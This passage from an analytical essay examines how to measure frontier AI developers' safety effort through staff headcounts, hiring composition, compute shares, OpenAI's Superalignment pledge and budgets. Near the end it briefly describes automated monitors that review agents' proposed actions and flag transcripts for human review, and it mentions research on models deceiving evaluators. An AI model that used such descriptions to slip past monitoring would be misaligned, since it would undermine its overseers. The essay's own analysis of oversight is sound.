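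Those answers weaken one defense of the companies' silence, which is that people disagree about what counts as safety work. That disagreement is a good reason to distrust an outsider's total, but it hardly justifies leaving out an approximate headcount when the question includes a definition and covers only named technical teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta evidently knew which teams qualified, since they listed them.

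Lists of teams also go out of date quickly. In its response, OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as head of safety systems and listed preparedness first among its subteams. Heidecke's departure became public the month the index came out, and the dispute over whether the preparedness team still existed followed in August. Constantin describes the preparedness team as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

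In early 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI's AI safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, citing two people with knowledge of the company. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of staff, according to the same article.

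With so few people, one resignation could remove a third or half of the team. But the report gives reason to doubt that headcount was the main problem. Safety staff at X, the social network that merged with xAI, repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and employees said the company ignored internal warnings. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualized images in the eleven days from December 29. More safety staff might have given more warnings, but managers would still have had to act on them.

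After the scandal, xAI began recruiting more safety staff. One safety role it advertised involved building models that detect abuse, spam and child-safety violations. Such a hire would count as safety staff on a broad definition, but would do little about cyberweapons. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute still found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

None of the estimates in the table has been audited, and only Glass.ai's total for the four developers was compared with total staff.

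| Date | Estimate | Who is included | Denominator | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | About 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers worldwide (McAleese) | Full-time safety researchers | None | Outside estimate from organizations and publications |
| August 2024 | About 16 of roughly 30 remained at OpenAI (Goldman) | Staff focused on long-term AI risks | The same group before the departures | Former employee, through the press |
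| Most of 2025 | Two or three at xAI (Siddiqui and colleagues) | AI safety team for major harms | None | Two unnamed people, through the press |
| September 2025 | 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI (McAleese's update) | Teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability | None | Outside estimate from websites and research output |
| March 2026 | 373 at four developers (Mint) | Anyone identified as doing safety-related work, including fellows and bug bounty participants | More than 11,000 staff | Outside search of public profiles and news |
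| March 2026 | 119 at Anthropic (Mint) | Same as for the 373 | None given | Outside search, disputed by Anthropic |
| July 2026 | More than 10 at Z.ai (Future of Life Institute) | Technical staff in its Safety Center | None | Company's survey answer |

Anthropic is the only company with its own figure in both McAleese's update and the Glass.ai count. On the same assumption of even growth, it had about 2,000 employees in September 2025 and 3,200 in March 2026, so McAleese's 40 safety staff would be 2 percent of the company and Glass.ai's 119 would be 3.7 percent. The safety share may have grown less than the difference between these percentages, because McAleese used a narrower definition. If the core teams had grown at the same rate as the company, the 40 would have become about 64. The other 55 people could be new safety staff hired at a faster rate than other employees, or people who were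 already there in 2025 but fell outside McAleese's definition.

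## How fast hiring changes what a staff share means

Anthropic's workforce probably grew by more than half between McAleese's count of its safety teams in September 2025 and Glass.ai's in March 2026. Whether safety staff became a larger or smaller share of the company in those months depends as much on total headcount as on the safety counts.

### Headcount since 2022

OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 near the end of that year, according to The Information. Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 over the same year.

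Anthropic's later figures come from its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 and amended a week later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes from the filing a more exact figure for the end of 2024, roughly 940 employees, compared with 5,300 in September 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the amended version puts headcount growth in the year to September 2026 at about 170 percent, which implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025. Auditors don't normally check headcounts, but investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so these numbers deserve more trust than a leak.

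OpenAI's most recent headcount figure comes from a Financial Times report, relayed by Tetley (2026) and based on two unnamed people. According to the report, OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

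| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | Press report |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | Press report |
| End of 2024 | – | about 940 | Company filing |
| September 2025 | – | about 1,960 | Calculated from the filing's growth rate |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | – | Press report, unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | – | about 5,300 | Company filing |
| End of 2026 | about 8,000 | – | Press report of a hiring plan |

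Anthropic's staff grew 62-fold in less than four years, tripling every year on average. OpenAI's grew 12-fold in about three years, a little more than doubling each year.

At these speeds, a headcount goes out of date within weeks. An organization chart of Anthropic by Palazzolo (2026), last updated on May 18, 2026, showed around 3,000 employees. If Anthropic grew at an even pace between the dates in its filing, it passed 3,000 in early March and had about 3,700 people by mid-May, so the published figure may have been ten weeks old. Epoch AI warns in the notes to its chart of revenue per employee that a staff count reported on one day may date from months earlier. To fill the gaps, it assumes that staff numbers kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. A ten-week-old count would cause little error at a company of stable size, but at Anthropic, dividing by 3,000 instead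 of 3,700 would overstate the safety share by more than a fifth.

### The composition effect

Even with exact totals, a falling safety share has two possible sources, and a simple identity separates them:

safety staff / all staff = (safety staff / research staff) × (research staff / all staff)

The number of research staff cancels out, so the equation holds for any company. The ratio of safety staff to research staff shows how a company divides its researchers between safety and other work. The ratio of research staff to all staff shows how far the company has grown from a laboratory into a business with salespeople, lawyers and recruiters.

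The invented company had 180 research staff when it employed 300 people and has 1,500 now that it employs 5,000. Both research figures include the safety workers.

| | Early | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 27 | 300 | 11.1 times as many |
| Research staff | 180 | 1,500 | 8.3 times as many |
| Staff outside research | 120 | 3,500 | 29.2 times as many |
| Safety staff / research staff | 15% | 20% | up by a third |
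| Research staff / all staff | 60% | 30% | down by half |
| Safety staff / all staff | 9% | 6% | down by a third |

Safety's share of all staff fell from 9 to 6 percent even though its share of research staff rose by a third. Research's share of all staff halved, so safety's overall share fell to 4/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of what it was. This is a composition effect, meaning that the overall share fell because the mix of jobs changed.

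The effect also changes how many safety workers the company seems obliged to employ. The critic who wanted 450 assumed that the safety staff should grow in proportion to every new hire, including salespeople. Keeping safety at its old 15 percent of research staff would take only 225 people, and the company has 300.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one. They apply each country's death rate at every age to the same mix of ages. The equivalent here is to hold the mix of jobs fixed. If research stays at its early 60 percent of staff, the safety share rises from 9 to 12 percent. If research stays at its later 30 percent, the safety share rises from 4.5 to 6 percent, which is also an increase of a third.

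But this defense works only for some definitions of safety work. If only alignment research and interpretability count, the company went from 20 safety workers to 120, but from 11 percent of research staff to 8 percent. Their share of all staff fell from 6.7 to 2.4 percent, mostly because research's share of the workforce halved, but also because the company shifted its researchers toward other work. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of a future model would be right to object, even after allowing for the growth in sales staff.

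### Evidence that the mix of jobs changed

The real developers don't publish a breakdown of their staff by type of work, so the best public evidence comes from their job postings. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analyzed the open roles on the companies' hiring pages in early March 2026 for Epoch AI. The rise in sales openings described earlier comes from this study. By then, sales and related roles were the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with 31 and 28 percent of openings, while research roles made up 12 and 7 percent.

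OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its listings, so it had about 700 listings in all. Around 50 of those would have been for research, and nearly 200 for sales and related work.

Many of the new commercial jobs have technical titles. Roles that help customers use AI, such as "Forward Deployed Engineer" and "AI Success Engineer", rose from 5 to 11 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. Dividing safety staff by all technical staff would therefore remove only part of the composition effect, because an engineer who installs software at a bank also counts as technical staff.

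Job postings are an imperfect guide to who works at a company. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing might lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. Companies may also recruit well-known researchers without advertising, so postings may understate research hiring. The Financial Times reported that most of OpenAI's planned new hires would work in product development, engineering, research and sales, but gave no numbers for each. It didn't list safety, though safety researchers could fall under research or engineering.

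Still, the gap between sales and research openings is wide enough to matter. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of Anthropic's roughly 3,100 employees did research in March 2026, and that 12 percent of the 2,200 people it added by the end of September did. Research would have dropped to 28 percent of the workforce in under seven months. If a safety program had grown in step with research, its share of all staff would have fallen by almost 30 percent, without any decision to give safety less weight within research.

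### Small starting numbers

Growth multiples favor companies that start small. In 2023, the video-creation company Synthesia, which had raised $156 million, grew from 139 to 300 employees, a slightly faster rate than that of OpenAI, which had raised $11 billion. Cohere, which develops language models, grew from 150 to 275. Anthropic had the highest multiple of the four companies, 3.5, followed by Synthesia, OpenAI and Cohere. OpenAI added the most people, 395, and Anthropic was second with 215.

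Growth rates are more misleading for safety teams than for whole companies because safety teams are smaller. A developer that goes from 3 safety workers to 12 can announce that it has quadrupled its team. A rival that goes from 100 to 180 has grown its team by only 80%, but it has added almost nine times as many people.

Small numbers also make the early share unreliable as a baseline. When Anthropic had 85 employees, moving two people from one category to another would have changed the safety share by more than 2 percentage points. At 5,300 employees, the same move changes it by 0.04 points. People at a very small company also tend to do several jobs, so somebody has to decide whether a founder who both writes safety papers and raises money counts as a safety researcher.

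The choice of starting date can then determine the conclusion. If ten of Anthropic's 85 employees had worked on safety at the start of 2023 (an invented number), the company would have needed about 620 safety workers in September 2026 to keep the same share. A research company can easily have ten safety workers before it hires a sales force, since almost everyone there is a researcher of some kind. A critic who starts measuring when a company was nearly all researchers will find that the safety share fell at almost any developer that later sold a product. A company that wants to show growth in its safety team will prefer the same starting date, because the team was tiny then.

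### New hires and existing staff

If a developer reports that 8 percent of the people it hired this year work on safety, the number means little unless readers also know what share of its existing staff works on safety.

How quickly hiring changes the share depends on how fast the company grows. If total staff grows by a fraction g in a year and a fraction h of the net hires work on safety, the share moves from s₀ to

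s₁ = (s₀ + g·h) / (1 + g)

Suppose safety staff make up 9 percent of a company but only 5 percent of its net hires. If the company grows by 5 percent in a year, the safety share falls to 8.8 percent. If it grows by 170 percent in a year, as Anthropic did, the share falls to 6.5 percent.

Anthropic added about 3,340 people in the year to September 2026, so at least 63 percent of its employees at the end of that period had joined within the year. The safety share of such a company mostly reflects its recent hiring. An old manufacturer with a small safety department can fairly blame decisions made decades ago, but a frontier developer mostly can't. Fast growth also lets a company recover quickly. If the company that fell to 6.5 percent kept growing at 170 percent, it could return to 9 percent in one more year by putting 10.5 percent of its net hires into safety.

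Recruitment announcements are a weaker guide than either share. The 32 safety and security specialists that Anthropic was reportedly hiring in 2026 would be about 1 percent of the people it added in the year to September. The company was surely filling other safety jobs too, so that figure isn't safety's share of its hiring. Such an announcement can't show whether safety's share of staff is rising or falling.

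In a headcount, a person hired last week also counts the same as someone who has spent three years studying how models deceive their evaluators. When most of a safety team is new, its experienced members spend part of their time training the others, so a team that doubles in size probably does less than twice as much work at first.

### Contractors and company boundaries

Comparisons between developers have a further problem, because the companies draw the line around their own staff in different places.

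Employing data labelers, who rate and correct examples used to train models, lowers a developer's safety share even if its safety team stays the same size. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open labeling roles at xAI, which suggests that it keeps its labelers in-house. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings; other developers tend to outsource the work or keep the hiring less visible. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 employees other than labelers, including 50 in safety, and one also employs 500 labelers. Its safety share is 3.3 percent, while the other's is 5 percent.

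Outsourcing can shrink the safety count too. On the broad list, the invented company has 700 safety workers, including 200 in trust and safety. If it moved those 200 jobs to an outside agency, its safety staff would fall to 500 and its total staff to 4,800. Its broad share would drop from 14 to 10.4 percent, even if the same people kept reviewing the same abuse reports. Headcounts also leave out AI agents that do work staff once did.

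Google DeepMind doesn't need a large sales force, because Google's existing sales organization distributes its Gemini models. If the invented company belonged to a conglomerate that supplied 2,000 of its 5,000 staff from central departments, including all 360 people in information security and in trust and safety, it would have 3,000 employees of its own. Its safety share would be 10 percent instead of 6 on the middle list, but 11.3 percent instead of 14 on the broad list, because the parent would employ more than half of the people on that list. Belonging to a large company can therefore make a developer look better or worse, depending on which jobs the parent takes over and which definition the analyst uses.

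xAI has the opposite difficulty, because its boundary moved when it merged with X and again when it came under SpaceX, the rocket company that *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names as its owner. An analyst could divide xAI's small team for major harms by the staff who build its models, by the combined staff of xAI and X, or by all of SpaceX. The last of these would compare a few AI specialists with thousands of people who build rockets.

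These differences also affect the estimate that 3.4 percent of staff at four developers work on safety, because it combines a company that hires its own salespeople with one that relies mostly on its parent company's sales staff.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the fairest pair to compare, since both sell their own products and neither seems to employ its own labelers. But in March 2026 OpenAI was advertising 21 jobs in chip design, 15 on a consumer device and 7 in robotics, while Anthropic had no openings in chip design and was concentrating on its core products. Each hardware engineer OpenAI hires slightly lowers the share of its staff who work on safety, so a lower overall share at OpenAI would be weak evidence that it neglects safety in its language models.

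### When a falling share reflects a change of priority

The most useful comparison is between safety staff and research staff at the same company on two dates, with the same list of safety work each time. This leaves out salespeople, recruiters and labelers, as well as a parent company's sales force. The ratio can also be used to compare developers if they count researchers in the same way, which is harder than it sounds. If the invented company reclassified the people who build its misuse safeguards as product engineers, safety staff would fall from 13.6 to 11.8 percent of research staff instead of rising from 15 to 20 percent.

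If safety's share of research staff falls on a consistent definition, the company has put a smaller fraction of its researchers on safety, and sales hiring can't explain the drop. A fall in the number of safety staff while the company grows is even clearer evidence. Kokotajlo described such a fall in OpenAI's long-term risk group in 2024, from about 30 people to about 16. Measured against OpenAI's 770 employees in late 2023, that would have taken the group from about 4 percent of staff to about 2 percent even if the company had hired nobody.

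Those departures were resignations as well as staffing decisions, which complicates the inference. When people quit because they distrust the company's direction, its safety team shrinks whether or not the company wanted that. Whether the company replaces them is more informative, because the company can choose to do so.

A shortage of candidates could also lower the share. McAleese estimates that the number of technical safety researchers worldwide grew by about 21 percent a year, while Anthropic's staff grew by 170 percent in a single year. To keep a large group of alignment researchers at the same share of staff, a company growing that fast would have to train people from other specialties as well as hire from the existing field. This explanation is more convincing for alignment research, where experience is scarce, than for security or misuse safeguards, where a company can hire from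 the wider software industry or borrow its own product engineers, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

Job postings could help show whether a developer's safety share is low because it can't find candidates or because it chose not to hire more. A developer that leaves many safety jobs open for months probably can't find the people it wants, while one that advertises few safety jobs as it fills hundreds of others has probably decided that it has enough safety staff. Denain and Hutcheson did not report safety roles separately, but anyone who saved the same hiring pages at regular intervals could count them.

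A company whose safety share falls only because it hired salespeople is harder to judge. Its managers can argue that salespeople bring in more money than they cost, so hiring them takes nothing away from safety and may pay for more of it. That argument is sound as far as the budget goes, but the company could still have hired fewer salespeople or expanded its safety team alongside them. The composition effect shows that managers did not move researchers away from safety. The company as a whole may still have come to care more about selling its models, and the sales share of its staff is better evidence on that point than the safety share.

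## Safety's share of computing power and spending

An exact count of safety staff would still miss most of what a frontier developer spends, because staff are not its largest expense. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 costs of three AI companies for which it could find enough data, and compute was the largest item at all three. The companies were Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed finances when they listed their shares in January 2026.

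| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column uses leaked projections that the company's prospectus has since superseded, but compute is also more than half of the total in the prospectus.

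Suppose the invented company, where 300 of 5,000 staff work on safety, spends 60 percent of its budget on compute, 20 percent on staff and 20 percent on other things. If its safety workers earn average salaries, they take 6 percent of the payroll, or 1.2 percent of the budget. If their projects also use 2 percent of the compute, that adds another 1.2 percent, for a total of 2.4 percent. Doubling the safety staff would raise the total to 3.6 percent. Keeping the same staff and tripling their compute would raise it to 4.8 percent, but measuring safety investment by headcount would miss that increase.

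### Anthropic's estimate for one week in July

Anthropic estimated that it used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute on safety work from July 13 to 20, 2026. The work it counted included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae. These categories resemble the narrow list of safety work plus dangerous-capability testing.

Safety's share of compute depends heavily on how Anthropic classified work that served both safety and capability. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced both equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. If, for example, another 4 percent of research compute went to such work, counting half of it as safety would raise the share from 6 to 8 percent, and counting all of it would raise the share to 10 percent. But the rule is conservative only for evenly balanced work. If a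 project that is mostly about safety also makes models somewhat more capable, and Anthropic counts all its compute as safety, the 6 percent includes some capability research.

Dean and Larsen propose a stricter rule, under which any compute that improves capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also benefits safety. Much alignment research could then count as capability work, and Anthropic's safety share would probably be below 6 percent. They admit that it is hard to define this crisply, and they mainly want to prevent companies from hiding work with large capability effects under another heading.

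Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, and journalists disagree about what it means. Soni, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* report that safety's share rose to 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research, which is compatible with that reading. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work.

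The first reading is much more likely. Anthropic's explanation of why its figures are conservative makes sense for both numbers only if both measure safety's share. Counting a balanced project as capability instead of safety would lower safety's share, but it wouldn't change how much research AI had carried out.

If 12 percent is safety's share of AI-driven research compute, its share of the rest of Anthropic's research compute must be below the overall estimate of 6 percent. The exact figure depends on how much of the compute AI directs. If AI directed a quarter of it, that quarter would contribute 3 of the 6 percentage points, and safety's share of the remaining compute would be 4 percent. AI could have directed at most half, because at that point AI-driven safety research would account for the full 6 percent.

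A single week is also a short sample for work that comes in bursts. If safety projects use 60 units of compute a week and all research normally uses 1,000, a large training run that adds 500 units would lower safety's share from 6 to 4 percent without any change in the safety work. Anyone comparing the July week with a later one would need to know which training runs were under way in each.

Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders could check it. The company calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips can be counted, and the machines they run in keep records of their use. It is much easier to confirm from those records that a job ran for 10,000 hours on a given set of chips than to confirm whether the job was safety research.

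Anthropic warns that compute doesn't represent its whole safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Business Today adds that some of the work depends more on human expertise. For example, a team that spends a month working out how a model might deceive its evaluators may use little compute. The compute share therefore probably understates safety's share of Anthropic's research effort, though by an unknown amount.

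Anthropic also expects its measurements to shift if developers agree to slow down together. If capability research shrank under such an agreement and safety research kept the same computing power, safety's share would rise without any new investment in safety.

### From research compute to all compute

Six percent of research compute is a smaller share of all the compute Anthropic pays for, because much of that total serves customers. The prospectus has enough detail for a rough estimate of that share.

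Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million more. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If safety took 6 percent of that remainder throughout the half-year, it used about $356 million of compute, or 4 percent of the total.

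The real figure could be lower, because Anthropic's own use of Claude includes work outside research, such as legal and sales work, so research compute may be less than $5.93 billion. It could also be higher, because the 6 percent covers only research. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which count as safety work on most lists, run whenever people use the product, and their compute is probably part of the cost of serving customers.

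Dean and Larsen's invented company disclosure illustrates how much the classifiers could matter. In it, capability research takes 64 percent of all compute, other research takes 4 percent, and safeguard classifiers take another 4 percent. The other research is therefore about 6 percent of research compute, very close to Anthropic's figure. If all of it counts as safety work, the company's safety share is about 6 percent of research compute, 4 percent of all compute, or 8 percent of all compute with the classifiers included.

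Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split of its compute between training, research and serving customers. In a passage of the filing quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), it describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Safety's share of compute is therefore better evidence of current priorities than its share of staff, because a company needs months to hire and train 50 alignment researchers but can move chips between projects much faster. The pool isn't perfectly flexible, however. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

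Total compute spending has grown so fast that even a constant share for safety would have meant rapid growth in safety spending. Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and its revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Its compute bill was therefore about $5.6 billion. Since that was four times the bill a year earlier, the earlier bill was about $1.4 billion. A safety program that received 4 percent of compute spending in both quarters would have grown from $56 million to $223 million a quarter.

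Dollar costs understate what a developer gives up when it uses chips for safety. Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so the chips it used for research could have earned money. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers. At that rate, the estimated $356 million of safety compute could have supported about $2.4 billion in sales. This is an upper estimate, because additional customers might pay less than existing ones and some chips are better suited to training than to inference. By the same reasoning, capability research gave up more than 15 times as much revenue, because it used more than 15 times as much compute.

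Critics of Anthropic have focused on that larger part of the budget. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, objected to the company's "massive" internal use of compute to accelerate AI research, among other things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He also defended the strategy behind it, arguing that a company has much more influence over its rivals' safety practices if its own models are among the best.

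If Amodei is right, some of Anthropic's capability spending also improves safety through the company's influence on other developers. No accounting of compute could measure that benefit, and a company could cite it to defend almost any split between capability and safety. Critics who doubt this influence will see Anthropic using about 94 percent of its research compute for something other than safety.

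### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI committed to it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. This excluded compute secured later, so the promise was much smaller than 20% of all OpenAI's compute would have been.

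The words "to date" limited the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in the summer of 2023. Compute it acquired later would increase the company's total but not the team's allotment. The table shows a fixed allotment at a company whose total compute doubles every year.

| | Total compute | Fixed pledge | Share of total | Amount needed to stay at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the pledge | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
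| After 1 year | 200 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| After 2 years | 400 | 20 | 5% | 80 |
| After 3 years | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 160 |
| After 4 years | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% | 320 |

OpenAI grew faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 total is 20,000 chips, or 1.2 percent of the 2025 total. OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity grew more slowly than its estimated H100 equivalents, because newer chips do more work for the same power. Measured in power, the pledged fifth would have shrunk to about 2 percent. Keeping 20 percent at the end of 2025 would have taken 340,000 H100 equivalents, more than three times the company's entire total two years earlier.

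"Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or it could also include capacity under contract for later delivery. If OpenAI's contracts in 2023 already covered everything it was using at the end of 2024, about 400,000 H100 equivalents, the pledge would have amounted to 80,000 H100 equivalents, or 4.7 percent of its total at the end of 2025.

The four-year period is ambiguous too. One interpretation is that the team would have a fifth of the 2023 chips throughout the four years. In the table's units, if capacity was 100, 200, 400 and 800 in successive years, the team would have used 80 units out of 1,500, or 5.3 percent. The other interpretation is that OpenAI would set aside a fifth of one year's compute and spread it over the period, which comes to 20 units, or 1.3 percent.

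Promising a fixed amount is reasonable for a company that doesn't know how much compute it will have in four years, because it can budget for a fixed quantity but not for a percentage of an unknown total. The team also got a figure that wouldn't shrink if OpenAI's fortunes declined. In Gan's model, safety instead gets a share of a growing stock, so even a constant 5 percent gives it twice as much compute after six months.

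OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even the smaller version. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving the company that his group had at times struggled for compute. Both accounts come from people on one side of a dispute, but OpenAI did dissolve the team less than a year into the four-year period.

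OpenAI moved the remaining members into its other research groups, which makes the rest of the pledge hard to assess. Their later projects may have used a good deal of compute, but someone would have to decide which of them were about controlling very advanced AI. Outsiders would also need to know the starting quantity, the amount used and the rule for counting it. Without all three, no one can audit a promise of safety compute, even with access to the company's records.

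### AI agents as safety labor

Staff and compute are becoming harder to tell apart because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do some of the work of safety researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. By the company's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" here means that the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

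In April 2026, Anthropic set nine Claude agents working in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a stand-in for how people might supervise AI systems more able than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. Over 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97 percent of the gap between a baseline result and the ceiling, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week.

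The more successful of these two efforts would add zero people to a headcount. Its $18,000 of compute would appear in the compute accounts, but only as about 0.0002 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026. Neither measure would come close to showing how much research the agents did.

If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, they made more than twice as much progress per hour as the agents, closing 23 percent of the gap in 80 hours while the agents closed 97 percent in 800. However, the last part of a gap is usually harder to close than the first. The agents had the advantage of costing about $22.50 an hour each, and nine of them could work around the clock. A company can buy many more agent hours in far less time than it takes to hire and train another researcher.

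People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which may be the hardest part for agents. The agents designed every experiment, as the software company Gaugr notes in a blog post. This arrangement suits problems with a numerical score, but many safety questions have none. Deciding whether a model is hiding its intentions, for example, may depend on the judgment of people who have studied the matter for years. A headcount of those people would remain useful even if agents ran all the experiments, because they set a limit on how much of the agents' work can be trusted.

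This single experiment, reported by the company that sells the agents, is good evidence that agents can do some safety research cheaply, but weak evidence about how much of the field's work they could do.

AI agents are already numerous enough to make staff ratios misleading. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, or five to six for every person the company employed at the end of September. Safety accounted for 12 percent of AI-driven research compute in July. If it also accounted for 12 percent of the agents, about 3,600 would have been working on safety at any one time, or 30 for each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic. Some tasks use far more compute than others, so the real number could be very different.

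Agents add labor to both safety and capability work. The invented company has 300 safety workers among its 1,500 research staff, or 20 percent. If agents do the work of ten extra people for every capability researcher but only two for every safety worker, safety's share of total labor, human and agent, falls to 6.4 percent. If those numbers are reversed, it rises to 48 percent. The staff ratio is 20 percent in both cases, so an outsider couldn't tell them apart even with perfect staff records.

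AI also does much of the routine work of monitoring other AI. At Anthropic, an automated system checks each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. In August, it reviewed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers, IT之家 reports. A small group of employees can therefore oversee a very large volume of activity, provided that the automated monitors select the transcripts that most need human review.

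This labor is also getting cheaper. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5. At that price, a safety team with an unchanged compute budget could run about two thirds more tasks. The discount also applies to capability research, so cheaper agents increase the amount of safety work without necessarily changing its share.

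### Safety budgets and revenue

None of the five largest frontier developers appears to publish a safety budget in dollars. Anthropic's prospectus groups its main costs under serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, and some of the cost of running safeguards under serving customers, so readers can't separate either from other spending. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock listing, and its accounts aren't public. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI are parts of larger companies. MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts, but Epoch AI's breakdown of them has no category for safety either.

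Comparing a developer's safety budget with its revenue could mislead readers, as Anthropic's accounts show. Readers would probably make that comparison if a developer did release a budget, because revenue is the most widely reported figure about any company. Suppose safety took 6 percent of research compute in the first half of both 2025 and 2026. Only the July 2026 week supports that number, and using it for 2025 is purely an assumption. The amounts below use Tom's Hardware's minimum estimates of research compute, $1.20 billion and $5.93 billion. Operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss, both from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*.

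| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | $72 million | $356 million | 4.9 times as much |
| Share of research compute | 6% | 6% | none |
| Share of all compute | 3.1% | 4.0% | up by 29% |
| Share of operating costs | 2.2% | 2.1% | down by 4% |
| Share of revenue | 6.2% | 2.2% | down by 65% |

Under the same allocation rule, safety's share rose or fell depending on what it was measured against. Its share of all compute rose because the portion used to serve customers fell from 44 percent to 27 percent. Its share of operating costs fell slightly because sales and marketing spending, which includes cloud partners' cut, grew sixteenfold. Its share of revenue fell by almost two thirds because revenue grew fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion.

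Still, safety spending as a share of revenue helps show whether a developer could afford more safety work, which the other measures do not. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute alone cost twice as much as the company earned, and investors were paying for much of its research, including any safety research. In the first half of 2026, the company came close to covering its costs, and in the second quarter it made its first operating profit. A company that said in 2025 that it couldn't afford more safety work would find that much harder to argue after its revenue had grown fourteenfold.

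A fall in safety's share of revenue shows that safety spending grew more slowly than sales. It doesn't show whether the company did less safety work, moved resources toward capability research, or did enough safety work. Profit would be an even worse denominator. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 included about $72.4 billion in accounting charges, mostly from its own rising valuation, so safety spending as a share of profit would have been meaningless.

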